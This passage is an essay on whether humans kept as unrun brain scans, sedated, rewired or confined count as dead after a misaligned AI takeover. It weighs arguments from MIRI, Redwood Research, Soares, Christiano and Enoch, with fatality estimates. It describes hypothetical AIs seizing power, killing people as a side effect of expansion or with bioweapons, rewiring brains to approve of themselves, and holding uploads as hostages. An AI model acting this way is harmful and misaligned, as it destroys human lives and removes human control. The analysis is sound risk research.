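# Do Stored, Sedated or Altered Humans Count as Dead After an AI Takeover?

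## The outcomes in question and the terms used

In an AI takeover, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power over the future. Discussions of takeover often treat human extinction as its natural end, but some writers on AI risk describe endings in which something of the human population remains, as recordings of brains, bodies without waking minds, or people whose desires an AI has rewritten. The ordinary use of the word "dead" does not settle how to describe these cases. For example, if an AI scans a woman's brain in enough detail to rebuild her mind, her body then dies, and the scan is stored but never run, it is unclear whether the AI has killed her.

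People who work on AI risk disagree about whether stored, sedated or altered humans count as dead, and the answer determines whether "AI will kill everyone" accurately describes a future in which humans end up that way. These outcomes are hypothetical. Nobody has scanned a human brain in anything like the detail needed to store a person as data, and most writers who describe these outcomes present them as possibilities, sometimes ones they think unlikely.

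These outcomes come up largely because preserving humans might take few resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a short and openly speculative piece from an AI safety group, starts from the claim that AIs with full power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But a very small motive might be enough to prevent that. Sparing physical humans would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, using well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually command. Keeping people only as computer models of their brains might take closer to a trillionth. The motive could come from the AIs' own preferences, or from trade, if some other power, such as aliens, offered something in return for keeping humans alive. Small motives would do much less to prevent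 killing during the takeover, when killing might help the AIs win.

An AI that cared only slightly about humans might well preserve them in a way that takes few resources, and those are the ways that make it unclear whether the preserved people count as dead.

### Five outcomes

The table shows what would be left of a person in each of five outcomes. These outcomes are simplified, and a real takeover could combine them. For example, many people might die in the fighting, while the AI scanned some of the survivors and confined the rest.

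| Outcome | Body | Brain structure | Awareness | Memories | Desires | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace left | Gone | Gone | None | Gone | Gone | None |
| Stored scans never run | Gone | Recorded as data | None | Recorded, never recalled | Recorded, never felt | None |
| Sedated population | Alive | Intact | None, or a drugged haze | Intact but out of reach | Intact but idle | None |
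| Altered population | Alive, perhaps changed | Rewired | Present | Kept in part or in full | Replaced | Only to pursue the new desires |
| Confined population | Alive | Intact | Full | Full | Full | Daily life, within limits the AI sets |

**No trace left.** The AI kills everyone and keeps no record. This is information-theoretic death, a loss of the brain's structure so complete that no possible technology could recover the person. Cremation is an everyday example. Nobody in the dispute doubts that these people are dead, so this case is a baseline for the others.

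**Stored scans that are never run.** In this outcome, the AI scans people's brains before their bodies die and stores the scans without running them, perhaps to sell to aliens it may meet later. The idea came up in 2024 in a long online discussion under the communications strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. One participant suggested that a hard drive of human brain states was roughly what some people had in mind when they conceded that a hostile AI "may not literally kill everyone". Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was giving his own opinion, thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the AI would store no human brain states for the long term, which leaves about the same chance that it would store some.

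**Sedated population.** Human bodies are kept alive but are permanently unconscious or drugged into a state without agency. It is hard to find anyone who predicts this. MIRI's communications manager came close to describing it in the same discussion, but only to dismiss it. She argued that an AI could almost certainly find a better way to get whatever it wants than "keeping Matrix-like human body farms running". (The comparison is loose, since the people in the film's pods live full lives inside a simulation.) Her critics replied that they were claiming only that an AI might care about humans a little, not that it would find human bodies useful. An AI that cared only about keeping human bodies alive could conceivably produce this outcome. The case is mainly useful for testing what counts as death, because sedation preserves the body and the pattern of the mind but takes away waking life,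 while a stored scan preserves the pattern without the body.

**Altered population.** An AI might like humans and still want to change them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare such an AI to human conservationists, who might well edit the agonising parasites out of nature if they could. Similarly, an AI with some weak urge to preserve humanity might preserve a version that it had made "more palatable". Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a gradual change, in which an AI lets humanity grow and develop but steadily tilts the process towards its own odd preferences, so that the altered people are distant descendants and no single person is suddenly rewired. Redwood Research gives a more direct example, in which the AI rewires everyone's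 brain to approve of it, and calls such outcomes unlikely.

In a **confined population**, people keep their bodies, minds and everyday lives but lose control of their collective future, a loss usually called disempowerment. Writers describe very different conditions. Redwood Research mentions humans alive in a shelter while the AI boils the oceans outside. Participants in the 2024 discussion spoke of an alien zoo, but also of a solar system or two under some surveillance, where daily life might even be better than it is now. *If Anyone Builds It* includes darker versions, such as a small habitable world where the AI grants people's spiteful wishes along with their kind ones. The book says of its whole list, "They aren't predictions".

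One of their examples does not fit the table. The AI digitises everyone's brain, puts the results in a simulated environment and leaves them alone, and the first people to master the environment become its permanent dictators. No biological body remains, yet these people think, want things and suffer under the dictators. Because their minds are being run, they have much more in common with the confined than with the people in storage.

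### Scans, emulations and preserved brains

A scan is data that in principle records a brain in enough detail to rebuild the mind, but it does nothing by itself. An emulation, which many writers call an upload, is a running computer model of a particular person's brain. Preserved brain tissue is the original organ, protected from decay by chemicals and cold.

Anyone who holds a scan can copy it, edit it or send it elsewhere, whereas a preserved brain is a single object. But a scan contains only what the scanner measured. A preserved brain still has whatever the preservation process did not destroy, including features that nobody yet knows to look for, and later technology might scan it or conceivably repair it.

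A scan also doesn't have to harm the person scanned. If the woman in the opening example had walked out of the scanner in good health, nobody would say she was dead because the device held a file of her. Bensinger describes such a case as one past with two possible futures, since both the woman and any later emulation of her would remember sitting down in the machine. It becomes unclear whether she is dead only when her body is gone and the file is all that remains.

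In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that an emulation of the woman could be her, though they offer their propositions tentatively and do not officially endorse them. They start from the substrate-independence thesis, which holds that conscious experience depends on carrying out the right computations and does not require carbon-based neurons. They infer that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and add that it can constitute survival for the emulated person, much as someone survives a coma and then resumes conscious life. Bensinger argues similarly that dying physically and continuing as an emulation need feel no different from stepping through a doorway, because no physical difference exists that could produce a difference in the experience. People who reject this expect the original to cease to exist while a copy wakes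 up with her memories. If they are right, even running the scan would not save the woman, which would settle the dispute about unrun scans. Most of the argument is therefore among people who accept that a *running* emulation could be her.

That puts a lot of weight on what "not running" means. Bostrom and Shulman treat the subjective length of an experience as a product:

subjective duration = clock time × speed of computation

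An emulation that runs at ten times normal speed for one year lives through ten subjective years. A stored scan or a paused emulation runs at zero speed, so it has no experiences, pleasant or unpleasant, however long it stays that way. When a paused emulation resumes, it carries on from the same point and cannot tell whether an hour or a century has passed unless it checks a calendar.

A paused mind and a mind that nobody will ever run again can thus be identical files on identical devices, so inspecting the devices today would not distinguish them. The difference is whether someone runs the mind later. One participant in the MIRI discussion imagined an AI that keeps humans as something like pets and simulates them for a day every billion years. Those people count as paused, but only barely, because each would live about ten days in ten billion years.

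The owner's intentions are only a partial guide to what will happen to the files. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping copies of the states of early AI systems so that those systems can receive benefits later, which means the plan is to run them. An AI that stored human brain states as trade goods would also have a plan of a sort. Bensinger estimated that, if an AI did this, there would be a less than 1% chance that it would meet willing alien buyers and that the sale would lead to a flourishing human civilisation. At the moment of the takeover, then, "never run" is a forecast about the files, and people can disagree about the forecast as well as about its meaning.

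### Death, extinction and outcomes as bad as death

People arguing about these cases often conflate three questions: whether a particular individual has died, whether humanity is extinct, and whether the outcome is as bad as death for the people in it, whatever it is called.

A takeover that killed seven billion people and confined the rest would cause death on an enormous scale without extinction. If every human being instead freely chose to become an emulation and left the body behind, someone who counts only biological humans would have to report that humanity was extinct. Redwood Research would report no extinction and no deaths, because it does not count an upload as a death if the person consents to it or would be fine with it on reflection. It considers humanity extinct if every human is dead, in its own sense of "dead", within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. The definition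 excludes humans who make an informed decision to cease to exist or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. How someone defines individual death will therefore tend to affect what they count as extinction, and a small change in the first definition can change whether a whole population counts as dead.

How bad an outcome is can vary independently of whether individuals survive and whether the species does. A person who is confined and tortured might prefer to be dead, even though she and the species are both alive. Bensinger pointed out in 2024 that adding "or worse" to a forecast of universal death makes it a different forecast. The essay *varieties of doom* makes the more general complaint that people use "doom" for some outcomes that are less bad than death and some that are worse, and switch between them in ways that make people seem to agree more than they do.

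Redwood Research deliberately makes its definition of death depend, at least in part, on how bad the outcome is. It counts a person as dead if an AI modifies her without her informed consent in a way that she would consider about as bad as death, or in a way that turns her into an extremely different person. But in the same notes, it separately says that living people could meet fates as bad as death or worse. The torture of an unmodified captive would presumably be one of these.

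There are four main views on this question. The first is that storing people without running them is killing them, so "AI will kill everyone" is still a fair summary of a future in which humans exist only as files. Bensinger's remarks imply this view, since he said that MIRI's staff would drop the phrase if they expected a few humans to stay biologically alive, as opposed to merely revivable. The second view is Redwood Research's, which judges an upload or alteration by whether that particular person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. The third is that a person is not yet dead while the structure of her brain is recoverable, so good preservation is like a very long coma. The fourth is that the question of who is alive is secondary, because humanity could permanently lose nearly all of its long-term potential (an existential catastrophe) even if everyone alive today lived on in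 comfortable confinement.

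## The view that storing people without running them is killing them

The clearest defence of the first view comes from the discussion under MIRI's 2024 communications strategy. MIRI wanted policymakers to understand that misaligned smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, including their own children, and it promised to say so bluntly. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, objected that the claim was too strong because he thought a takeover was less than 50% likely to kill literally every human. Since MIRI was promising to say exactly what it believed, he asked it either to talk about AI killing "high fractions of humanity" or to defend the word "everyone". To defend it, MIRI would have to argue that AIs would at most keep some brain scans to sell to aliens, and would not keep humans alive and happy or quickly revive them.

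Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, replied that she didn't expect her audiences to find a sale of brain scans reassuring, and that discussing it would use up credibility for little benefit. Bensinger agreed, and added that he would be uncomfortable with the word "everyone" if he expected an AI to leave some people "biologically alive", but not if he expected them to be only "information-theoretically revivable".

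In the MIRI thread, Greenblatt conceded that it is fair to describe an AI as killing all of us if it physically kills every human, scans some of them and sells the scans, though he would want a caveat in some places. He also accepted leaving out distracting details, as long as the simpler message leaves the audience with more accurate beliefs. Another participant was less forgiving, pointing out that MIRI had just announced it would ignore advice to protect its credibility by not sounding weird.

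Greenblatt and Bensinger would both say that people stored on a hard drive without being run have been killed. They disagreed mainly about how likely that outcome is compared with a future in which people go on living.

### How likely is it that someone opens the archive?

It is much easier to describe storage as killing if nobody will ever run the scans. Bensinger's two estimates bear on this: about a 50% chance that the AI stores any scans for the long term, and less than 1% that scans stored for trade lead to a flourishing human civilisation. Multiplying the two gives a ceiling:

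chance of a flourishing civilisation through trade < 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or 0.5%

His actual figure may well be lower, because the 50% also includes archives that an AI keeps for reasons other than trade.

Out of 1,000 takeovers, then, Bensinger would expect about 500 with no archive and fewer than five in which trade brings back a flourishing civilisation. The two estimates don't cover what happens in the other 495 or so. The files might sit untouched until the hardware fails, or the AI might run the scans itself, from curiosity or faint goodwill, or sell them to aliens who want a human zoo. The people in the zoo would be awake, even if they weren't flourishing. The chance that someone opens the archive could therefore be higher than 0.5%.

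Later in the MIRI thread, Bensinger said he thought there was far less than a 10% chance that humanity would get a small future somewhere, whether on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo or around a star. He said he wouldn't use such confident language if he thought the chance was even 10%. His list covers most of the ways the scans could end up running in tolerable conditions, so on his forecast nearly all archives either stay unused or get used for something much worse.

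The asteroid is also relevant to his definition. People living on a computer would have no biological bodies, yet Bensinger treats a decent chance of such a future as a reason to stop saying that AI will kill everyone. This fits his belief that an emulation can be the same person as the original. Although he first drew the line at biology, his considered position seems to be that people are dead if only a record of them remains and it is very unlikely that anyone will run it. Someone could accept that definition, be more hopeful about aliens, and conclude that MIRI should change its wording.

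Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, takes a stricter view that depends much less on the forecast. He agrees that an AI might plausibly save our brain states and sell them to alien trading partners. But in the comments under his post, he said that every plausible continuation of humanity he can see involves something he counts "pretty squarely" as death, because the AI destroys everyone's body first. He groups restoration by aliens with other "exotic afterlives". He pointed out that most people profess to believe in an afterlife but still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding a caveat about heaven.

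Soares is right about how people talk. Someone who believes in heaven isn't lying when she says thin ice could kill you. But the ice has nothing to do with heaven, whereas the AI makes the scan and decides what happens to it. If the AI also runs the scan, the revival is part of what it does to people, and it seems odd to leave that out of a prediction about what AI will do to people. In his estimates under the same post, Greenblatt didn't count people as killed if the AI preserved their brains and revived them later. Soares's comparison works best when revival is remote and depends on strangers, and works badly when the AI plans to revive everyone as soon as it has built its factories.

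Soares agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he means that humanity will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology. So neither he nor Bensinger uses "dead" to mean merely that humanity has lost control of the future.

### Would most people see a difference?

Kaj Sotala, another participant in the MIRI thread, thought most people would see the distinction as nitpicking. If they heard that some humans might be kept as brain scans, and that someone might inflict arbitrary cruelties on those scans, they would count this as everyone being killed "(or worse)".

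Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought the difference mattered a good deal. Greenblatt had in mind a future in which the AI gives humans a solar system or two, because doing so takes few resources, and they have decent lives there rather than being kept as mistreated scans. Habryka was happy to set aside futures in which humans survive only because an AI wants to torture them. Greenblatt said Habryka had described his view fairly, but that he also thought horrible violent conflict was reasonably likely.

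Although Bensinger was defending MIRI's wording, he objected that Sotala's added "(or worse)" changes the claim. If an AI keeps a million people alive and tortures them, "everyone will be killed (or worse)" can be true while "everyone will be killed" is false. A forecaster could consistently give 90% to the broader claim and 40% to the narrower one, so evidence for the broader claim doesn't justify asserting the narrower one.

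Part of the disagreement was about whose judgement counts. One participant pointed out that Habryka was saying the difference really matters, while Sotala was saying an average reasonably smart person wouldn't see it as meaningful. People were also imagining different scenarios, either the hard drive or a violent coup whose survivors go on living on Earth. The participant who drew this contrast expected ordinary people to be much more alarmed by the hard drive, and thought they might have good reasons. If so, Sotala is right about scans but wrong about survivors, which is roughly where Bensinger originally drew the line.

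These are all impressions of what other people would think. One reader's reaction to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development with two endings, is a small piece of evidence for Sotala's side. In the ending where the race to build AI continues, the AI infects most of the world with biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) quotes this passage, including the word "revival", and still introduces it as "the part where everyone dies".

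### Why an AI might store scans

The robots in *AI 2027* keep the scans partly for study, and an AI might well want a record of the species that built it. Writers on takeover have spent more time on three other motives, usually as reasons for keeping humans alive, but these could also lead an AI to keep scans.

The first is slight concern for humans. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued for this in the comments under Soares's post. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expects AIs to have messy preferences too. He thinks there are many ways an AI could end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it, and that nobody can be confident it won't.

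Soares doubts that this would help. He thinks that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *resembling* humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of us, which he doesn't count as sparing anyone.

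The second motive is trade with aliens. An AI that expands through space might meet other civilisations, and some of them might want to buy humans or human brain states. One reader of Soares's post asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there could be many alien civilisations, so a few might care even if the average one doesn't. A commenter under the Redwood Research notes was more doubtful. He thought a fair number of aliens would need to be kind in a very specific way, sad that humans in particular no longer existed and not consoled by a trillion happy beings somewhere else.

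The third motive is trade with civilisations that the AI will never meet, which writers call acausal trade because the two sides never communicate. A civilisation that has built AI safely and has resources to spare could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have just won a takeover, and reward the ones that treat their makers kindly. An AI that has won a real takeover can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Keeping the humans would take very little of its resources, so it might keep them in case there is a reward. Christiano mentions that humans would gladly give up resources in such a trade to survive.

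Soares said that one version of this idea, in which distant agents cooperate because they reason in similar ways, had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. Habryka found arguments of this general kind stronger than the appeal to kindness, but complained in the MIRI thread that they are circular. The reward has to come from civilisations that solved alignment, so the argument is weakest if alignment is very hard, which is also when humans would most need rescuing. Greenblatt answers that even a tiny fraction of civilisations might be enough if they spent a reasonable share of their resources on it. He admits that the AI would also have to care about such offers, and that this isn't obvious.

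People who understand all three motives still give very different odds. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would fail to protect them from industrial expansion. Together, these give about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough. A commenter under his notes shared many of his intuitions but couldn't go above 10–15% for the AI caring even a little. He put 1% on preferences from training, 1% on trade with human civilisations that survived in other branches of quantum history, and 5–10% on aliens. None of these numbers comes from a model or from data, and the gap between them reflects how little anyone knows.

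The AI's motive for storing people also affects whether it will ever run them. An AI that stores people because it cares about them has a reason to run the scans eventually, while one that stores them to sell has no such reason and may never find a buyer. An archive that nobody ever opens is therefore most likely to come from an AI that treats the scans as goods or historical records. The view that storage is killing is most convincing in that case, and less convincing the more the AI cares about the people it has scanned.

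### If the AI saves the scans, why not the people?

Greenblatt's main reply to the hard-drive scenario was that keeping humans physically alive doesn't take many more resources. An AI motivated enough to scan everyone would probably be motivated enough to leave them in their bodies, and he suggested to MIRI that this might be an important crux.

In the Redwood Research notes, he estimates that even preserving the Earth from industrial damage would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Shelters on a ruined Earth would take less than that, and emulations perhaps a trillionth. Christiano similarly guesses that the extra resources an AI could get by killing humans are between a billionth and a trillionth of the total. If the AI's eventual resources were a budget of $1 trillion, emulating humanity would cost about $1, and preserving the Earth would cost less than $1,000.

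The gap is large in relative terms, perhaps a factor of a thousand. An AI whose concern for humans was worth $50 out of that trillion would pay for the emulations but might not pay for the planet. In absolute terms, though, both prices are tiny. An AI's concern would have to fall within a narrow range to cover one and not the other, and nobody has a good reason to expect that. Another participant in the MIRI thread argued that any whim strong enough to make an AI save brain states should also be strong enough to make it accept living humans, especially if the humans clearly say they want this.

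The trillionth is also the figure for *running* people. Greenblatt gives no figure for storing them without running them, but it would presumably be lower, since storage needs no computation. So an AI that stored scans and never ran them would be choosing not to spend even the last dollar in the example. An AI selling scans to aliens might do that, but it would be strange for one that had made the scans out of kindness.

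Greenblatt added an argument about consent. Suppose an AI devotes a tiny share of its resources to what humans want, and they still end up as emulations. He saw two likely explanations. The humans may have preferred emulation, in which case it would be very misleading to say that the AI killed them. Or keeping their bodies alive may have taken too many resources, which he considered possible but somewhat implausible. The main drain on resources he could think of was fighting the humans, which would count against emulations as much as against bodies.

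The *AI 2027* scenario suggests a problem with that last step. Its AI kills people because they are in the way, and its robots then scan the brains of the dead, so the AI doesn't have to choose between killing people and scanning them. In the MIRI thread, someone argued that slaughtering billions of people wouldn't be very useful to an AI, since even wars between countries almost never kill such a large share of the population. Greenblatt agreed that it was unlikely to be very useful, but noted that an AI that barely cares about humans might kill them for a barely useful advantage. Even if an AI cares too little to spare people during the takeover, it might still care enough to scan their brains afterwards.

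There are at least two other reasons why an AI might prefer files to people. The first is speed. Greenblatt's low prices assume that the AI doesn't mind a delay of a month or so. An AI that heavily discounts the future would mind, and so would several AIs racing one another for territory. For such AIs, scans might be attractive because they could store the scans and carry on building. (Scanning eight billion brains would take time as well, so they might settle for a sample.)

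The second is security. Soares argues that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking people apart is easier than watching them forever. This is a strong reason not to leave people free, but it doesn't apply to people stored as files, who can't build anything. A commenter replied that an AI could run several superintelligent police officers for every human, and that this wouldn't take many resources compared with feeding people. If so, the security argument applies only until the AI is so far ahead that humans no longer threaten it.

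On balance, Greenblatt's argument greatly weakens the claim that "everyone" will die, but it barely affects the claim that people stored on a hard drive are dead. There is a fair chance that an AI willing to store scans would also be willing to leave some people alive, so by Bensinger's own standard MIRI shouldn't say that AI will kill everyone. But if an AI does kill everyone and stores their scans without running them, they are still dead, even if it could easily have spared them.

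### When someone cruel opens the archive

Running the scans isn't always better than leaving them in storage. In the MIRI thread, Habryka mentioned the risk that an AI would torture the uploads it had, and another participant imagined simulated people going through "insane things" as pets. The Redwood Research notes describe how this could happen without sadism. An AI might threaten to harm humans to get something from another power, or a third party might pay it to carry out such a threat. Greenblatt expects that this would produce outcomes worse than death, but he thinks it unlikely because it's unclear why anyone would care enough to do specific things to one powerless group of humans.

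But the hopeful story about trade assumes that someone cares what happens to the stored people. A threat to hurt people works only on a party that wants them unhurt, so if there are aliens who would pay to rescue humanity, the scans are also valuable as hostages. An AI that stores the scans purely as goods has no reason to ask what a buyer wants them for, so whether the people are rescued or meet something horrible could depend on who gets the scans first.

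Digital storage allows worse torture, because a torturer with a scan can make thousands of copies of a person and restart each of them from the beginning, while a human prisoner is a single victim who will eventually die. But a person whose scan stays in storage forever suffers nothing there.

It follows that being stored could be worse for someone than being erased. If no experience counts as zero, storage is the better prospect only if

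chance of a good revival × how good it would be > chance of a cruel revival × how bad it would be

Suppose the chance of a good revival is 1%, which is higher than the chance Bensinger would give of trade leading to a flourishing civilisation, and that a cruel revival would be ten times as bad as a good one would be good. Then storage is worth having only if the chance of a cruel revival is below 0.1%. Neither Bensinger nor Greenblatt gives a figure for that chance. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and it could be far too low if a cruel revival involved many copies.

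If someone sympathetic wipes the drive shortly before a cruel buyer comes to collect it, this kills nobody on Soares's version of the view, because the people on the drive died when their bodies did. The answer is less clear on Bensinger's version. There, they count as dead because it is so unlikely that anyone will run the scans, but in this case the buyer was about to run them.

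## The view that it depends on what each person would accept

On the second view, an AI that scans people to turn them into emulations has killed those who would find the idea horrifying, but not those who would gladly become emulations. Ryan Greenblatt set out this view in 2025, in the footnotes to his notes for Redwood Research, to decide whom to count in an estimate of fatalities.

He counts an alteration without informed consent as a death if the person would find it as bad as death, or if it makes her extremely different, for instance by changing her preferences so much that she does very different things. He counts an upload as a death only if the person didn't agree to it and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection, perhaps because she strongly dislikes what happens to her afterwards.

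Suppose the AI doesn't ask a woman for consent, but she would have given it. If the AI uploads her, she counts as alive, because she would be fine with it on reflection. If it rewires her into an extremely different person, she counts as dead, because she would survive that change only if she had actually consented.

Extinction requires the takeover to leave every human dead in this sense within 300 years. Greenblatt doesn't count humans whom the AI simulates later with no real causal link to people alive now. An AI could also cause extinction without killing anyone, by sterilising everybody and letting them live out their lives. Nobody would be left after a century or so.

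### How the estimates add up

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction, and that it would kill about half of the people now alive in expectation. The Redwood Research notes give three routes to extinction. Industrial expansion contributes 15%, and AIs that actively want to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them, contribute 4%. Killing in order to win or keep power contributes 5%, but this figure applies only to takeovers in which industrial expansion doesn't wipe everyone out. Treating the three as independent gives

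chance of extinction = 1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ 22%

Simply adding the three figures gives 24%. Both are close enough to 25% for guesses this rough.

For expected deaths, he combines the takeovers that kill everyone with those that don't:

expected deaths = 25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

The 35% is the average share of people who die when humanity survives. Greenblatt doesn't show how he got it, but his other figures give about the same result. Short of extinction, industrial expansion kills an average of 14% of people across all takeovers, or about 16% across the takeovers in which it leaves someone alive. Killing during the takeover accounts for about 21%, excluding extinctions. Active motives have a further 4% chance of killing many people but not everyone, which might add 3%. A person's chance of surviving all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64%, so around 36% of people die.

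An expected loss of half the population is an average across possible takeovers. In a quarter of them nobody is left, and in the rest about two-thirds of people survive on average. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill a majority of people or almost no one.

His estimates have changed a little. In the MIRI thread in 2024, he gave a 20% chance of extinction if misaligned AIs gained full control, and a 50% chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something at least as bad. In the comments under the Redwood Research notes, he later raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something similarly bad to them, from about 25% to perhaps 35%. He also put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If that 25% covers only extinction from industrial expansion, which he had originally put at 15%, his total for extinction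 would rise to about 32%. He added that much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

### Applying the definition

| Outcome | Is the person dead on Greenblatt's definition? |
|---|---|
| No trace left | Yes |
| Stored scans never run | The footnote doesn't settle it, but he later said yes |
| Sedated population | Yes, if she didn't consent and would consider permanent sedation as bad as death |
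| Altered population | Yes, if she didn't give informed consent and the change is extreme or, to her, as bad as death |
| Confined population | No, however bad the conditions |

The footnote describes an upload as "digitizing and emulating someone's brain", but a scan that stays in storage is only digitized. When a commenter under the Redwood Research notes raised paused uploads, Greenblatt agreed that never being unpaused counts as death. He expects this to be rare because running uploads takes so few resources.

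His answer about paused uploads doesn't depend on what the person would accept. A man might happily agree to have his scan stored forever as a memorial, but it would be odd to say his agreement keeps him alive. He seems more like someone who makes an informed decision to cease to exist, a case Greenblatt excludes from extinction. So the definition needs a condition about running the scan as well as one about consent.

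The definition also has trouble with slow change. If an AI steers humanity towards its own odd preferences over many generations, it may never alter any one person very much. Children born with the new preferences have no earlier ones to lose, so nobody dies from the change under this definition. It is less clear whether humanity is extinct at the end. Greenblatt makes an exception for humans who knowingly turn themselves into something very inhuman, but these people didn't knowingly choose to change.

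### Why ask people what they would accept?

People already treat the same physical change differently depending on whether the person chose it. If a woman converts to a religion after years of thought and comes to want different things, her friends will say she has changed. If captors produced the same convictions with drugs, her friends might well say they had lost her.

Greenblatt's definition applies this attitude to a takeover. A count of fatalities that ignored consent could include everyone if they all chose to become emulations, or no one if an AI rewired them all to adore it. Either count would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what people had lost.

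The definition is also useful because people disagree about whether an emulation is the original person, and nobody knows how to prove who is right. A woman who expects to wake up in the computer can count uploading as survival, while her brother, who expects only a copy to wake up, can count it as death. Both can use the same forecast to judge, by their own standards, how likely they are to die.

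Relying on consent that nobody gave is harder to justify. Doctors do this when they operate on an unconscious stranger because she would presumably agree. But if someone takes your car without asking, it is a poor defence that you would have lent it to him. David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) starts from this puzzle and separates two concerns about autonomy. Sovereignty roughly means having the final say over your own life, while nonalienation means that your life fits your own deepest commitments. The unconscious patient can't have her say, but doctors can still try to treat her in a way that fits her commitments.

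Suppose an AI uploads a woman without asking her, because it correctly predicts that she would approve. It may also respect her commitments, but it violates her sovereignty, because she was awake and it could have asked. This is a serious wrong, although it is hard to see how failing to ask could by itself determine whether she survived. Hypothetical consent therefore works better as part of a test for death than as an excuse for what the AI did.

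### Whose reflection counts?

"On reflection" could mean after a second thought or after a month of argument. A commenter under the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI deciding that it knew better than people did what they would want after about a month of thought. The commenter guessed that most fully informed people wouldn't call uploading death, but that most people with their current beliefs would consider it closer to death than to survival. If so, an AI that uploaded everyone would have killed most people by their current standards, but few by the standards they would hold if fully informed. The commenter wondered whether an online poll could change minds in that discussion, but a poll would mostly record first reactions, and Greenblatt's definition depends on considered judgments.

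Greenblatt admitted that this was messy. He was tempted to say that people who would be fine with it on reflection hadn't died, but he didn't think counting every upload without informed consent as a death would change his numbers much. Keeping people physically alive takes few extra resources, and he expected much of the effort to save humans to come from a wish to satisfy their actual preferences. The commenter was less confident, at least about aliens who might offer something in exchange for humanity's survival. Those aliens might be kind to us without asking what we want, roughly as we are kind to trees.

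It also matters when the AI asks whether a person accepts what it does to her. Suppose it uploads a woman who has always dreaded uploading, and the emulation wakes up, remembers her breakfast and says that she feels fine. The emulation would have the same memories and give the same report whether or not the original woman had survived. The AI might also have edited her slightly to make her more content, without making her an extremely different person. If her later answer decided whether the woman had survived, an AI could make a killing count as survival by editing the emulation to approve of it.

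Greenblatt's definition rules out the crudest version of this trick. One of his examples of death is an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it, so approving afterwards doesn't stop someone from counting as dead. But for uploads he says only that the person would be fine with it "on reflection", which could still mean the later answer.

An AI could influence what people would accept without directly altering anyone's brain. People often come to want what they can get, and philosophers call these wants adaptive preferences. Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that such preferences are less autonomous when injustice has shaped them. This affects how much satisfying them adds to a person's well-being and how strong the reasons are against interfering with them.

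This criticism would apply to most preferences that people formed in response to an AI takeover. If the AI has boiled the oceans, a woman living in a computer may sincerely stop missing her body because it could no longer survive anywhere. She may be better off for that, but her contentment is poor evidence that she would have accepted uploading while Earth was still habitable.

The obvious remedy is to ask what the woman would have accepted before the change, given accurate information about what was coming. But people can be bad at predicting how they will feel about a very different life, so what she says afterwards should still count as evidence of what she would have said beforehand if she had known more, provided that the AI has left her mind alone. It shouldn't overrule her earlier judgment.

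### Agreeing under threat

An AI might ask everyone for permission and still leave them very little choice. The same commenter described an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between dying, living at some basic standard, and becoming uploads with a standard of living perhaps a thousand times higher. Most would choose uploading on reflection, but the commenter called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best".

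Consent given under threat can still count, depending on who made the threat. Enoch, in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, describes a case in which Badguy threatens Goodguy, who pays Bodyguard to protect him. Goodguy would have kept his money if nobody had threatened him, yet Bodyguard is entitled to the payment.

The AI in the commenter's example is Badguy, because it created the danger that makes uploading attractive. But suppose one AI is about to kill everyone, and a second AI, which had nothing to do with the takeover, offers to upload them. The second AI is more like Bodyguard, and people's agreement would count for much more. Yet a woman who accepts would be in the same condition in both cases. The source of the threat determines who is to blame, and it would be strange if it also determined whether she was alive.

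Enoch's title suggests treating her agreement as a choice of one thing over another. She accepts uploading over death, but may not accept it over an ordinary life on Earth. Greenblatt's phrase "fine with it" is unclear about which comparison to use. If uploading only has to be better than dying, an AI could force everyone into pleasant simulations and kill hardly anyone. If it has to be as good as the life the AI took away, putting people in the same simulations might count as billions of deaths. Since the question is whether uploading is a death, comparing it with death seems more sensible.

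Even then, a person can accept an upload without expecting to survive it. A mother might be sure that uploading would kill her and still agree to it, so that her children would have someone very like her to talk to. Greenblatt's definition counts her as a survivor because she consented, although by her own standards she is dead. So the definition doesn't always let people apply their own beliefs about survival, even though letting them do so was one of the best reasons for adopting it.

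### When people give different answers

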